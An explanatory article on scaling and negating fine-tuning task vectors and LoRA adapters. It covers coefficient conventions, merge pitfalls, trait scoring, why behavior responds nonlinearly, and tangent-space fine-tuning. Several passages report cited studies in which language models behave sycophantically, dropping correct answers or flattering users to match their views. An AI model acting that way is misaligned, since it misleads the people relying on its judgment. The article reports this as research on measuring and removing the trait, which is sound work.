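# Scaling and Negating Behavioral Fine-Tunes: How Linear the Effect Is and Whether Subtraction Removes a Trait

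## Task vectors, adapters and the coefficient that scales them

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as customer-service dialogues or, in a safety experiment, a few thousand flattering answers. This changes the weights slightly. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a list of differences, one for each weight. Researchers can then halve the differences, double them or flip their signs, and add the result back to the original model.

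If adding a fine-tune's full list of weight changes makes a model more flattering, adding half of each change might produce half the increase in flattery, and subtracting the full list might make the model blunt. Neither edit requires new training or data. The weights change exactly linearly with the coefficient, but the model's behavior may not, because many layers of nonlinear operations lie between the weights and the output text.

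### The task vector and λ

The usual name for the list of differences, the task vector, comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). If θ₀ is the weights of the base model and θ_ft is the weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is τ = θ_ft − θ₀. The edited model has the weights θ₀ + λτ, where λ (lambda) is the scaling coefficient.

"Base model" means the model before the fine-tune in question, even if it has already been fine-tuned for something else. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for personality traits such as extraversion. Both models had already been trained to follow instructions, so θ₀ for each is its instruction-tuned weights.

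| λ | Weights | What the model is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ₀ | the base model |
| 0.5 | θ₀ + 0.5τ | halfway between base and fine-tuned model (interpolation) |
| 1 | θ₀ + τ | the fine-tuned model |
| 2 | θ₀ + 2τ | as far again beyond the fine-tuned model (extrapolation) |
| −1 | θ₀ − τ | the same distance from the base model, in the opposite direction (negation) |

Training produced only two of these models, at λ = 0 and λ = 1. The others come from arithmetic on the weights, so training gives no assurance that they produce sensible text, but trying another λ requires no further training. In a recent example of the usual practice, *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) tried ten values of λ from 0.1 to 1.0, all with the same trained weights, on a model that answers questions about Portuguese well-drilling reports. Ilharco and colleagues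 picked λ on held-out validation data. That is a sensible way to get a good model, but a single best λ doesn't show the shape of the curve on either side of it.

Papers differ in the letter they use for the coefficient, and sometimes in which model a coefficient of zero gives. Sun and colleagues write α for the coefficient called λ above. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, also use α, but they train two opposite fine-tunes for each style, such as polite and impolite, and interpolate between them. With τ₊ and τ₋ for the two task vectors, their model is θ₀ + ατ₊ + (1 − α)τ₋. At α = 0 this is the impolite model, and at α = 0.5 it is the base model plus half of each task vector. The base model lies on the line between the two fine-tunes only if the task vectors point in exactly opposite directions or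 one of them is zero. An α of −1 in their plots therefore means going past the impolite model, not negating the polite fine-tune.

### Adapters, and how to scale them

A task vector from full fine-tuning is as large as the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, shrank it by freezing the base weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. Take one weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and learns two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where the rank r is small, often below 20. The update to the matrix is

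ΔW = (α/r)BA

and the layer computes W₀x + ΔWx for an input x. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the size Hu and colleagues cite for GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, and a rank-4 adapter stores 98,304 numbers. B starts at zero, so the model begins training as an exact copy of the base. Collect the ΔW of every adapted matrix, put zeros everywhere else, and the result is an ordinary task vector.

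The constant α in that formula is easy to confuse with λ, but α is a training setting. It multiplies BA from the first step, so it affects what A and B become. Training with twice the α therefore gives a different adapter, whereas setting λ = 2 doubles the strength of the same adapter. Hu and colleagues considered α roughly interchangeable with the learning rate, but *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) disputes this and finds gains from raising α that no change of learning rate reproduces. The scaling convention also varies between adapters. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation page for the widely used PEFT library describes a variant that divides α by the square root of r. With α = 16 and r = 16, the standard factor is 1 and the variant's is 4, so someone who rebuilds ΔW with the wrong one is off by a factor of four before applying λ.

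Multiplying one of an adapter's two matrices by c scales its update by c, but multiplying both scales it by c². For example, let r = 1 and α = 1, let B be the column (2, 1), and let A be the row (1, 3). The update BA then has rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). To apply it at λ = 0.5, we can halve B to (1, 0.5) and keep A unchanged, which gives rows (1, 3) and (0.5, 1.5), half the original update. If we also halve A to (0.5, 1.5), the product has rows (0.5, 1.5) and (0.25, 0.75), only a quarter of the original. Negating both matrices leaves the update unchanged because the minus signs cancel, so (−2, −1) times (−1, −3) again gives rows (2, 6) and (1, 3).

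*Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes negating a LoRA adapter by flipping the sign of B only, because flipping both A and B leaves their product unchanged. Under the paper's principle, negation should reverse the change an adapter makes to the network's internal activations, even if that doesn't mean flipping the sign of every parameter. (IA)³ adapters multiply activations by a learned vector l, so the correct negation is 2 − l. An activation that the adapter raised by 30 percent then goes down by 30 percent instead.

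Software does not always follow the principle. The library documented in AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* offers three ways to combine LoRA adapters, and its default multiplies A and B alike. A second option multiplies B by λ and A by the absolute value of λ, which repairs the sign and leaves the squaring. The third works on ΔW directly and scales it correctly. By the formulas in the documentation, a single adapter ends up with these effective coefficients:

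| λ intended | ΔW scaled directly | A and B both times λ | B times λ, A times absolute λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

An experimenter who used the default and plotted a trait against λ would see the trait increase on both sides of zero and might wrongly conclude that negation backfires, when the merge caused the increase at negative λ. AdapterHub also normalizes the weights unless the user turns that off, so λ doesn't set an absolute scale by default. In PEFT, a safe option is `rescale_adapter_scale`, described in Hugging Face's *Helper methods*, which multiplies the adapter's scaling factor once and restores it afterwards.

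### Switching off, negating, and subtracting from another model

Reports that someone "removed" a trait by subtraction can refer to quite different operations.

The easiest operation is switching an adapter off, which means setting λ to 0. Since ΔW is added to frozen weights, removing it restores the base model exactly, unless the fine-tune also trained bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output). Hugging Face warns that disabling the adapter leaves those altered biases in place. Switching the adapter off only undoes the fine-tune, so a base model that already flattered its users will still flatter them just as much.

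Negation sets λ below zero, which is meant to reduce a trait below its level in the base model. The developer first trains the base model to show more of the unwanted trait, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the base model. Ilharco and colleagues did this with toxic language in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that writes some toxic text even without encouragement. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with adapters and also tried it on Alpaca-LoRA, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA. They trained Alpaca-LoRA further on toxic answers and subtracted only that further change, so Alpaca-LoRA counts as the base model even though it is already fine-tuned. Negation is not guaranteed to work, because training establishes only that adding τ strengthens the trait and doesn't test the effect of subtracting it.

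The hardest case is subtracting the vector from a model that picked up the trait some other way. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), for example, fine-tuning for warmth made models more inclined to agree with users' false beliefs as a side effect, raising their error rate by 11 percentage points when users stated such beliefs. If σ is the change in weights from the warmth fine-tune and τ is a sycophancy vector trained separately on the original model, subtracting λτ from the warm model gives θ₀ + σ − λτ. This equals the base model θ₀ only if σ = λτ, which is very unlikely when the two come from different datasets. The subtraction can still help, but only to the extent that both fine-tunes changed the same mechanisms in the model. Sun and colleagues tested the same kind of transfer with addition instead of subtraction, applying personality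 vectors to a Korean-language model and a role-playing model derived from the same Llama model.

Mixing adapters this way brings back the problem with A and B. Zhang and colleagues define addition as adding A₁ to A₂ and B₁ to B₂, which yields (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂). This product contains the two updates, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, but also the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither task vector. Adding or subtracting the full ΔW matrices avoids the cross terms.

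### Scoring a trait

To measure how a trait responds to λ, researchers need a numerical trait score, which they get in three main ways.

One way to measure a trait is with a judge model, a second language model that reads each answer and rates it against written instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives its judge a separate prompt for each trait, including sycophancy and humor, and scores answers to 20 questions that were not used to construct the intervention. Judge models have their own biases, so it helps to compare them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) checks its judge, gpt-oss-20b, against GPT-4.1-mini, which earlier work had validated on human ratings. Both rate the same answers from a third model, so neither grades its own.

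A classifier is a smaller network trained to sort text into two classes. Ilharco and colleagues ran Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, on a thousand generated texts. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis trained a classifier for each style and used its output probability as the score. Classifiers take little compute and give consistent scores, but they detect only what resembles their training data.

Sun and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory, a psychology questionnaire with 44 items covering openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Because language models give unreliable answers to self-report forms, they posed the items as interview questions and used a GPT model as a judge to rate the replies from 1 to 5.

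A trait score alone can be very misleading, because a model that outputs gibberish also scores low on traits such as flattery. In the toxicity experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, one comparison method reduced toxic output to zero but severely damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Studies therefore include a control task unrelated to the trait, such as accuracy on a different problem, perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better), or an instruction-following benchmark like AlpacaEval. Many also add a coherence score, in which a judge rates whether the answer makes sense. Ilharco and colleagues also tested adding a random vector of the same size as τ, to check that the direction of the change mattered and not just its size.

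Another check is to use an eliciting prompt, which explicitly instructs the model to show the trait. A negated model may behave well on neutral questions but revert when asked for the old behavior, and testing only with neutral questions would miss this.

Results for sycophancy depend heavily on the choice of test. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe or want at the expense of sound judgment. In its factual form, a model that would otherwise answer correctly gives a wrong answer because the user favors it.

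Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they examined. They traced part of it to the human ratings used in training, because raters were more likely, all else equal, to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. In one of their tests, they told the assistant "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after a correct answer and counted how often it retracted the answer. In another, GPT-4 judged whether feedback on a poem or an argument was more positive when the user claimed to like it. An edit to a model could easily change one of these scores without changing the other.

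Studies of sycophancy also need a control task that gives the model a good reason to change its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopt one from a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 followed the user much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21 percent of the time against 78), but it also followed the trustworthy source much less often (27 percent against 98). When Shapira and colleagues zeroed out a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models, the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. Subtraction edits weights too, so a lower sycophancy score may mean only that the model has become stubborn, and researchers can't rule that out without the control task.

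### What "linear" would mean

Write s(λ) for the trait score of the model θ₀ + λτ. Whether scaling works like a dial breaks down into three questions.

- Is the response monotonic? The score should never fall as λ rises.
- Is it proportional? Equal steps in λ should give equal steps in the score, so that s(λ) − s(0) = kλ for some constant k.
- Is it mirror-symmetric around zero? A step of −λ should lower the score by as much as a step of +λ raises it: s(0) − s(−λ) = s(λ) − s(0).

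Suppose the base model scores 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the fine-tuned model (λ = 1) scores 4. If the change in score is proportional to λ, the model scores 3.5 at λ = 0.5, 5 at λ = 2 and 2 at λ = −1. A response that is proportional across positive and negative λ, with a positive constant k, is also monotonic and symmetric, but a response can have both of these properties without being proportional. For example, if the change in score is proportional to λ³, the score always rises with λ and the changes at λ and −λ are equal and opposite, but the change at λ = 0.5 is only an eighth of the change at λ = 1.

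That example also shows why a high correlation is weak evidence that the effect is linear. Sun and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between their scaling coefficient and the questionnaire score, but λ and λ³ also correlate at about 0.92 over the range from −1 to 1.

The rating scale can also break the symmetry. The base Llama model of Sun and colleagues already scores 4.24 out of 5 on openness, so its score can rise by only 0.76 points but can fall by 3.24. Large steps up and down therefore could not change the score equally, even if the underlying effect were symmetric. For classifier scores, converting probabilities to log-odds, which have no floor or ceiling, removes this limit but not the curvature that comes from the network.

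## Why a linear change in weights can give a nonlinear change in behavior

Several steps lie between λ and a trait score. The edited weights produce hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the network. The last hidden state produces logits, one raw number for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, random sampling turns the probabilities into text, and a judge or classifier turns the text into a trait score. Any of these steps can make the trait score nonlinear in λ, and a plot of the score against λ doesn't show which did.

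### The Taylor expansion in λ

Fix a prompt and let f(θ) be the logits that the model computes with weights θ. A Taylor expansion writes the logits of the edited model as a sum of powers of λ:

f(θ₀ + λτ) = f(θ₀) + λJτ + ½λ²H[τ,τ] + …

J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight, taken at the base weights, so Jτ is the rate at which the logits change with λ at λ = 0. H[τ,τ] is the second derivative in the same direction, which is how fast that rate changes. If every term after λJτ were zero, the change in the logits would be exactly proportional to λ.

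The first-order term outweighs the second as long as |λ| is much smaller than 2‖Jτ‖/‖H[τ,τ]‖, where the bars denote size. Doubling λ doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Suppose the second-order term is a tenth as large as the first at λ = 1 and has the same sign. A logit that would rise by 1 from the first-order term alone then rises by 1.1. At λ = −1 the first-order term changes sign but the second-order term doesn't, because λ is squared, so the logit falls by only 0.9. At λ = 4 it rises by 5.6 instead of 4, and at λ = −4 it falls by 2.4 instead of 4.

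A network's output can change nonlinearly with its weights even if the network has no nonlinear operations. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and fine-tuning raises these weights to 2.2 and 3.3. If we scale the fine-tuning change by λ, the output for an input of 1 is (2 + 0.2λ)(3 + 0.3λ) = 6 + 1.2λ + 0.06λ². At λ = 1, the last term adds only 0.06. At λ = 10, the output is 24, but the first-order approximation predicts 18. At λ = −10, both weights are zero, so the output is 0 instead of the predicted −6. Fifty such layers would give powers up to λ⁵⁰, and a real transformer also has nonlinear operations.

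Linearity in λ is different from linearity in the input at fixed weights. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports the second kind, finding that a linear map predicts each layer's hidden states from the previous layer's almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.99 out of 1. The network with weights 2 and 3 is exactly linear in its input, yet it is quadratic in λ. The paper's score is also high largely because each layer adds only a small change to the state it receives. When the linear map predicts only those changes, the score drops considerably.

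*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) uses a three-layer linear network to give a reason to expect small higher-order terms in fine-tuning. After one training step, the only higher-order term is proportional to the square of the error signal, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the output. This signal is large in pretraining, but a pretrained model already does fairly well on the new data, so its error signal is small and the square is even smaller. The argument applies to λ = 1, where training stopped. It does not cover λ = 5, which moves the weights five times as far as training did.

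Measurements partly support this. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors between 0.0007 and 0.018 for four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, with the smallest errors in the two largest models. The tasks were simple, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) ran a similar check at fine-tuning distances of 0.05 to 0.25 percent. Scaling a fine-tune that is already at 0.25 percent by any λ above 1 moves it outside that range.

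Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, found larger gaps. They proved a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can drift from a first-order version of itself, the kind of model that tangent-space fine-tuning trains. The limit depends on how smoothly the outputs change near the base weights, and penalizing distance from those weights during training tightens it. They then trained adapters on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with a first-order model alongside each. Without the penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.21 on a grammar task and 0.54 on a sentiment task. For scale, the divergence between certainty and a fair coin flip is 0.69. The strongest penalty reduced the figures to 0.11 and 0.32. Because the two models were trained separately, the figures reflect differences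 in training as well as curvature.

The most direct evidence on style and behavior comes from *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026). They expanded the hidden states, not the logits, as a Taylor series in the coefficients of LoRA adapters. For a single adapter with coefficient λ, the error of the first-order approximation is at most λ² times half the largest second derivative between 0 and λ, summed over the components of the hidden state. They trained adapters for three habits: heavy use of analogies, bullet points and archaic language. Then they replaced each weight edit with its first-order effect, a fixed vector added to the hidden states at every layer, and counted how often a classifier detected the requested habits, alone and in combination.

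| Model | Full weight edit | First-order vectors only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% |

The first-order term accounts for most of the behavior on Qwen, but on Mistral, analogy use falls from 77.5 percent to 0.3 percent. Leaving out higher-order terms could cause this drop, but so could averaging. Kunda and colleagues averaged the derivative over many prompts to get one vector per layer, which discards any part of the first-order effect that depends on the individual prompt.

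### From logits to probabilities

Now suppose the network's logits are linear in λ. A user shares a weak poem, and the model either praises it or criticizes it. With only two options, the log-odds of praise equal the difference between the two logits, so they are also linear in λ. If the log-odds are, for example, −3 + 3.3λ, the probability of praise is 1/(1 + e^(3 − 3.3λ)).

| λ | Log-odds of praise | Probability of praise |
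|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6.3 | 0.2% |
| 0 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | −1.35 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 97% |

The response is S-shaped because it is plotted as a percentage, not because anything nonlinear happened in the network. The first half of the fine-tune adds 16 points and the second half adds 37. Negation looks weak on this scale, because adding the task vector raises praise by 53 points and subtracting it lowers praise by less than 5. But both edits change the odds of praise by a factor of 27, from about 1 to 20 up to 1.35 to 1, or down to about 1 to 545.

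With more than two options, the probability of a particular word can rise and then fall. Suppose the model can describe the poem as "fine", "good" or "brilliant", with logits of 2, 2λ and −4 + 4λ.

| λ | "fine" | "good" | "brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |

With a classifier that detects only "good", the trait would appear to peak between λ = 1 and λ = 2 and then fade, while with one that counts either word of praise, it would rise steadily in an S-shape. Log-odds don't fully remove the nonlinearity. The log-odds of "good" or "brilliant" together rise by 2.0 between λ = −1 and λ = 0 and by 3.4 between λ = 2 and λ = 3, because "brilliant", the stronger word, gradually makes up more of the combined probability.

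Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this pattern is general in a simplified language model. They studied activation steering, which adds a multiple of a vector to the hidden states without changing the weights. In their model, the logits are exactly linear in that multiple, and each concept corresponds to its own set of words. As the multiple grows, the probabilities of most words rise to a single peak and then decline, with words outside the target concept peaking earlier than words within it. The probabilities of the few words that the vector favors most keep rising, and the total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. Real concepts don't divide the vocabulary so neatly, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same qualitative behavior when they tested their predictions on eleven language models.

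### From probabilities to a score

An answer contains many tokens, and the scoring rule determines how their probabilities combine. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, and each independently has log-odds of −3 + 3.3λ of flattering the user. If a judge marks the answer as sycophantic when at least one sentence flatters, the base model scores 62 percent. Negation at λ = −1 lowers the score to 4 percent, while addition at λ = 1 can raise it only to 100 percent. Negation therefore looks stronger than addition here, although the same change in log-odds made it look weak earlier.

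In practice, each sentence depends on the earlier ones, because the model generates each word based on what it has already written. An answer that opens with praise tends to continue that way. This pushes whole answers toward one extreme or the other, so a small change in the probability of the first few words can change everything after them.

Some experiments use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. In the two-option example, the model then criticizes the poem at every λ below 0.91 and praises it at every λ above. Averaging over many prompts that switch at different values of λ smooths the curve, but the slope then reflects how varied the prompts are as well as how the network responds.

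Averaging probabilities over prompts can also make a linear change in log-odds look nonlinear. Suppose half the prompts in a test have log-odds of −6 + 3.3λ and the other half 3.3λ. Every prompt responds linearly and symmetrically, but the log-odds of the average probability rise by 1.15 from λ = 0 to λ = 1 and fall by 2.92 from λ = 0 to λ = −1. Computing log-odds for each prompt before averaging avoids this problem. They are best computed from the model's token probabilities where possible, because counting sampled answers works poorly when the rate is near zero. At a true rate of 0.2 percent, about one in seven samples of 1,000 answers would contain no flattering ones, leaving the log-odds undefined.

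Judge scales add their own floors and ceilings. On a scale where 0 means "no flattery" and 100 means "extreme flattery", a balanced answer and a needlessly cruel one both score 0, so the score would not change if negation made a neutral model hostile. A scale that runs from hostile through neutral to flattering would show the reversal.

### A symmetry test for positive and negative λ

Measuring a score at λ, 0 and −λ makes it possible to separate what reverses with the sign from what doesn't. For a score g:

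- odd part = [g(λ) − g(−λ)]/2
- even part = [g(λ) + g(−λ)]/2 − g(0)

The odd part is the reversible effect, which moves the score by the same amount in opposite directions when the vector is added or subtracted. The even part is the effect that adding and subtracting have in common, such as general damage to the model. Together with g(0), the two parts reproduce all three measurements. In the Taylor expansion, the odd part contains the terms in λ, λ³ and so on, and the even part contains those in λ², λ⁴ and so on.

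The first two rows below apply the test to the poem example. The third is an invented result for a control task.

| Score | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of praise | −6.3 | −3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Probability of praise (%) | 0.2 | 4.7 | 57.4 | 28.6 | 24.1 |
| Control-task accuracy (%) | 60 | 70 | 66 | 3 | −7 |

On the log-odds scale, flipping the sign of λ fully reverses the effect. On the percentage scale, the same model shows a large even part, meaning a change that is the same for both signs. This comes only from converting log-odds to probabilities, so the test needs a scale without a nearby floor or ceiling. In the control task, the two edits lower the score by about 7 points on average, and the sign of λ raises or lowers that drop by another 3.

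A single step inside a transformer can produce both parts. Most layers first normalize the hidden state, which means dividing it by its overall size. Let the hidden state be (0, 4), where the second number holds information about the prompt, and let the edit add (3λ, 0), a push along a trait direction. Dividing by the length of the sum gives these values:

| λ | Trait direction | Information about the prompt |
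|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.83 | 0.55 |
| −1 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Reversing the sign of λ reverses the trait value, but doubling λ no longer doubles it. The information about the prompt shrinks by the same amount for λ and −λ. When λ is large enough in either direction, the trait overwhelms that information, which is one way that amplifying a trait and negating it could both make a model less capable.

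The random vector that Ilharco and colleagues used as a control is useful in this test. A random vector is as likely as its negative, so over many draws the odd part of its effect averages to zero, and the even part measures the damage due to the size of the edit alone. If the task vector's even part on a control task is much larger, the damage comes from something specific to that vector. An even part of zero doesn't prove proportionality, since a λ³ response also has no even part, so it helps to test several values of λ.

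### How far an adapter acts as a constant push

In the normalization example, the edit added the same vector whatever the prompt. A LoRA adapter need not do that, because it multiplies its input by a matrix and can add something different for every prompt. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, measured how much of a trained adapter's effect depends on this freedom. If z(x) is the hidden state that reaches an adapted matrix for input x, and μ is the average of z over many inputs, then what the adapter adds splits exactly in two:

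ΔWz(x) = ΔWμ + ΔW(z(x) − μ)

The first part is the input-independent component, one fixed vector per matrix. The remainder varies with the input and averages to zero. (Both belong to a single adapter, unlike a component common to several task vectors.)

Gröger and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Across nine behaviors, a fixed component, the same for every input, accounted for 89 percent of the squared size of what the adapters added to the hidden states. That figure alone is weak evidence, because hidden states for different inputs have a lot in common, and even an adapter with random weights moves them in broadly similar directions. Interventions on four traits gave stronger evidence. Keeping only the fixed component preserved 88 percent of the adapters' gain in trait score over the base model, while removing it and keeping the remainder preserved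 33 percent.

The two percentages add up to 121. They would add up to 100 if the trait score responded linearly to what the adapter adds, so the response is nonlinear somewhere between the adapter and the score. The pattern fits saturation, in which either component alone can produce most of the full effect on some answers.

The result is weaker in some settings. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same matrices without the low-rank constraint, the fixed component alone kept 69 percent of the gain on traits, and removing that component left 26 percent. Estimating the average, μ, at the last token of the prompt gave the strong result for LoRA, but averaging over all prompt positions cut the retained gain on traits to 55 percent.

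The four traits were answering in French, talking like a pirate, answering as a grumpy critic and writing in bullet points. These are simple traits, and each calls for the same style whatever the question. Factual sycophancy is more complicated because the model must work out what the user believes before agreeing. An input-independent change might still be enough if the base model already has that ability. On tasks such as repeating the input or returning its last word, where the correct output is different every time, the input-independent component kept 92 percent of the gain. Fixed vectors trained directly could also make 14 models answer with fawning flattery. Neither experiment tested whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure from the user.

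To the extent that an adapter adds the same vector to every input, multiplying the adapter by λ multiplies that vector by λ, and negating the adapter reverses the vector. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a similar but more general first-order correspondence between weight updates and shifts in hidden states, and cautions that it may not hold for large changes.

The layers above can still respond nonlinearly. If G(h) is what they compute from a hidden state h, a small push b changes their output by about J_G(h)b, where J_G is the table of derivatives of G at h. Different inputs have different hidden states, so the same push affects them differently. As the push grows, it also changes the hidden state enough to change the derivatives. In a multi-layer adapter, the early layers also change the inputs z that the later adapted matrices receive.

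Gröger and colleagues isolated this effect by training one constant vector per layer, with no matrix, and rescaling it. What each vector adds to its layer is then exactly proportional to the multiplier.

| Multiple of the trained push | Average gain in trait score | Gain if proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.217 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 0.868 |
| 4 | −0.011 | 1.736 |

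Half the push gave less than a fifth of the gain, and doubling the push removed most of the gain. Some of the decline comes from the scoring. For three of the four traits, the score was word overlap with a model answer, so a response in an exaggerated pirate style would lose points for using different words. The hidden states are evidence of a real change as well. At up to half the trained strength, they were about as far from the base model's usual states as those states are from one another. At the trained strength they were about one and a half times as far away, and at four times the trained strength they were more than twice as far.

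A further experiment suggests why small pushes have so little effect. Gröger and colleagues switched LoRA adapters on only while the model read the prompt, or only while it wrote the answer. Across six behaviors and tasks, the adapters kept 83 percent of the gain when active only during reading and 12 percent when active only during writing. In two small Llama models with a pirate adapter, they then applied only the constant component, and only during reading. Each answer either took on the persona in its first words or never did.

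## Fine-tuning methods designed to make scaling linear

Ordinary fine-tuning optimizes the model only at λ = 1, so several research groups have changed the training to get task vectors that scale more predictably. The strictest method, tangent-space fine-tuning, trains a first-order approximation of the network, which has no terms in λ² or higher. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) applied it to task vectors, and most later methods try to keep its benefits with less computation. Almost all the measurements so far come from image classifiers, not language models.

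### Training the first-order approximation

The procedure has three steps.

1. Replace the network f by the first two terms of its Taylor expansion around the base weights: f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀). The first term is the base model's output for input x, and the second is the first-order change, with the derivatives J now written as ∇f.
2. Train θ on the task with the usual data and loss. The result is a task vector, τ_lin = θ_lin − θ₀.
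3. Pick any λ and compute f(x; θ₀) + λτ_linᵀ∇f(x; θ₀).

The derivatives are taken at θ₀ and stay fixed during training, so for a given input the second term is a fixed quantity times λ. This means the change in the output scales exactly with λ, doubling when λ doubles and reversing when its sign flips. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input.

In the earlier example, the network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. For an input of 1, the output is 6, and the derivatives are 3 for the first weight and 2 for the second. If a and b are the changes in the two weights, the approximation is 6 + 3a + 2b. If the training target is 7.26, changes of a = 0.21 and b = 0.315 reach it, because 3 × 0.21 + 2 × 0.315 = 1.26. Scaling both changes by λ gives 6 + 1.26λ, which is 4.74 at λ = −1 and 18.6 at λ = 10. The output is guaranteed to be linear in λ only while the approximation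 is used. With the same changes, the ordinary network outputs 2.21 × 3.315, or about 7.33, at λ = 1, and its output is again nonlinear in λ.

A language model's outputs are logits, so the log-odds between any two next tokens are exactly linear in λ, but the softmax makes the probabilities nonlinear. The linearity also holds only for a fixed text, and changing λ can change the text the model writes.

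### Linearizing after training

A simpler option, post-hoc linearization, is to fine-tune the ordinary network and then insert its task vector into f_lin. In the small example, weight changes of 0.2 and 0.3 give 7.26 in the ordinary network but 7.2 in the approximation. The gap arises because training never optimized the approximation.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images by matching them to text labels. They fine-tuned three sizes of its image encoder on eight tasks, including classifying car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. To test negation, they subtracted one task's vector and measured accuracy on that task (the target) and on ImageNet, a large general image collection (the control). They tried λ from 0 to −1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the value that lowered target accuracy most while preserving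 at least 95 percent of the base model's control accuracy. The table lists target accuracy, then control accuracy, as percentages averaged over the eight tasks.

| Version | ViT-B/32 (small) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 / 63.4 | 55.2 / 68.3 | 64.4 / 75.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0 / 60.7 | 19.2 / 64.6 | 18.0 / 72.5 |
| Post-hoc linearization | 14.8 / 60.3 | 10.8 / 64.8 | 12.1 / 71.8 |
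| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 10.9 / 60.8 | 11.3 / 64.8 | 7.9 / 72.5 |

The 95 percent rule keeps control accuracy close to its permitted minimum in every edited model, so the methods differ mainly in target accuracy. Tangent-space fine-tuning removes more of the skill than ordinary fine-tuning at all three model sizes. But post-hoc linearization achieves much of the same gain without new training, and on ViT-B/16 it does slightly better. Linearization probably helps because it removes the even part of the vector's effect on the outputs, which allows a stronger subtraction before control accuracy falls too far.

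CLIP rescales the image encoder's output to a fixed length before comparing it with the text labels. The final scores are therefore not exactly linear in λ, even when the encoder's output is, but the rescaling doesn't change which label scores highest.

### Why linearity alone does not explain task arithmetic

Adding and subtracting task vectors works even when the fine-tuned network does not behave linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by linearizing networks after fine-tuning. This should change almost nothing if, as earlier researchers had suggested, fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves linearly anyway. Instead, linearization clearly lowered accuracy on the individual tasks. When they added all eight ordinary task vectors to one model, it lowered average accuracy from 71.4 to 57.1 percent on ViT-B/32 and from 85.1 to 75.2 percent on ViT-L/14. The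 higher-order terms that linearization removes therefore contribute to the effect of ordinary task vectors.

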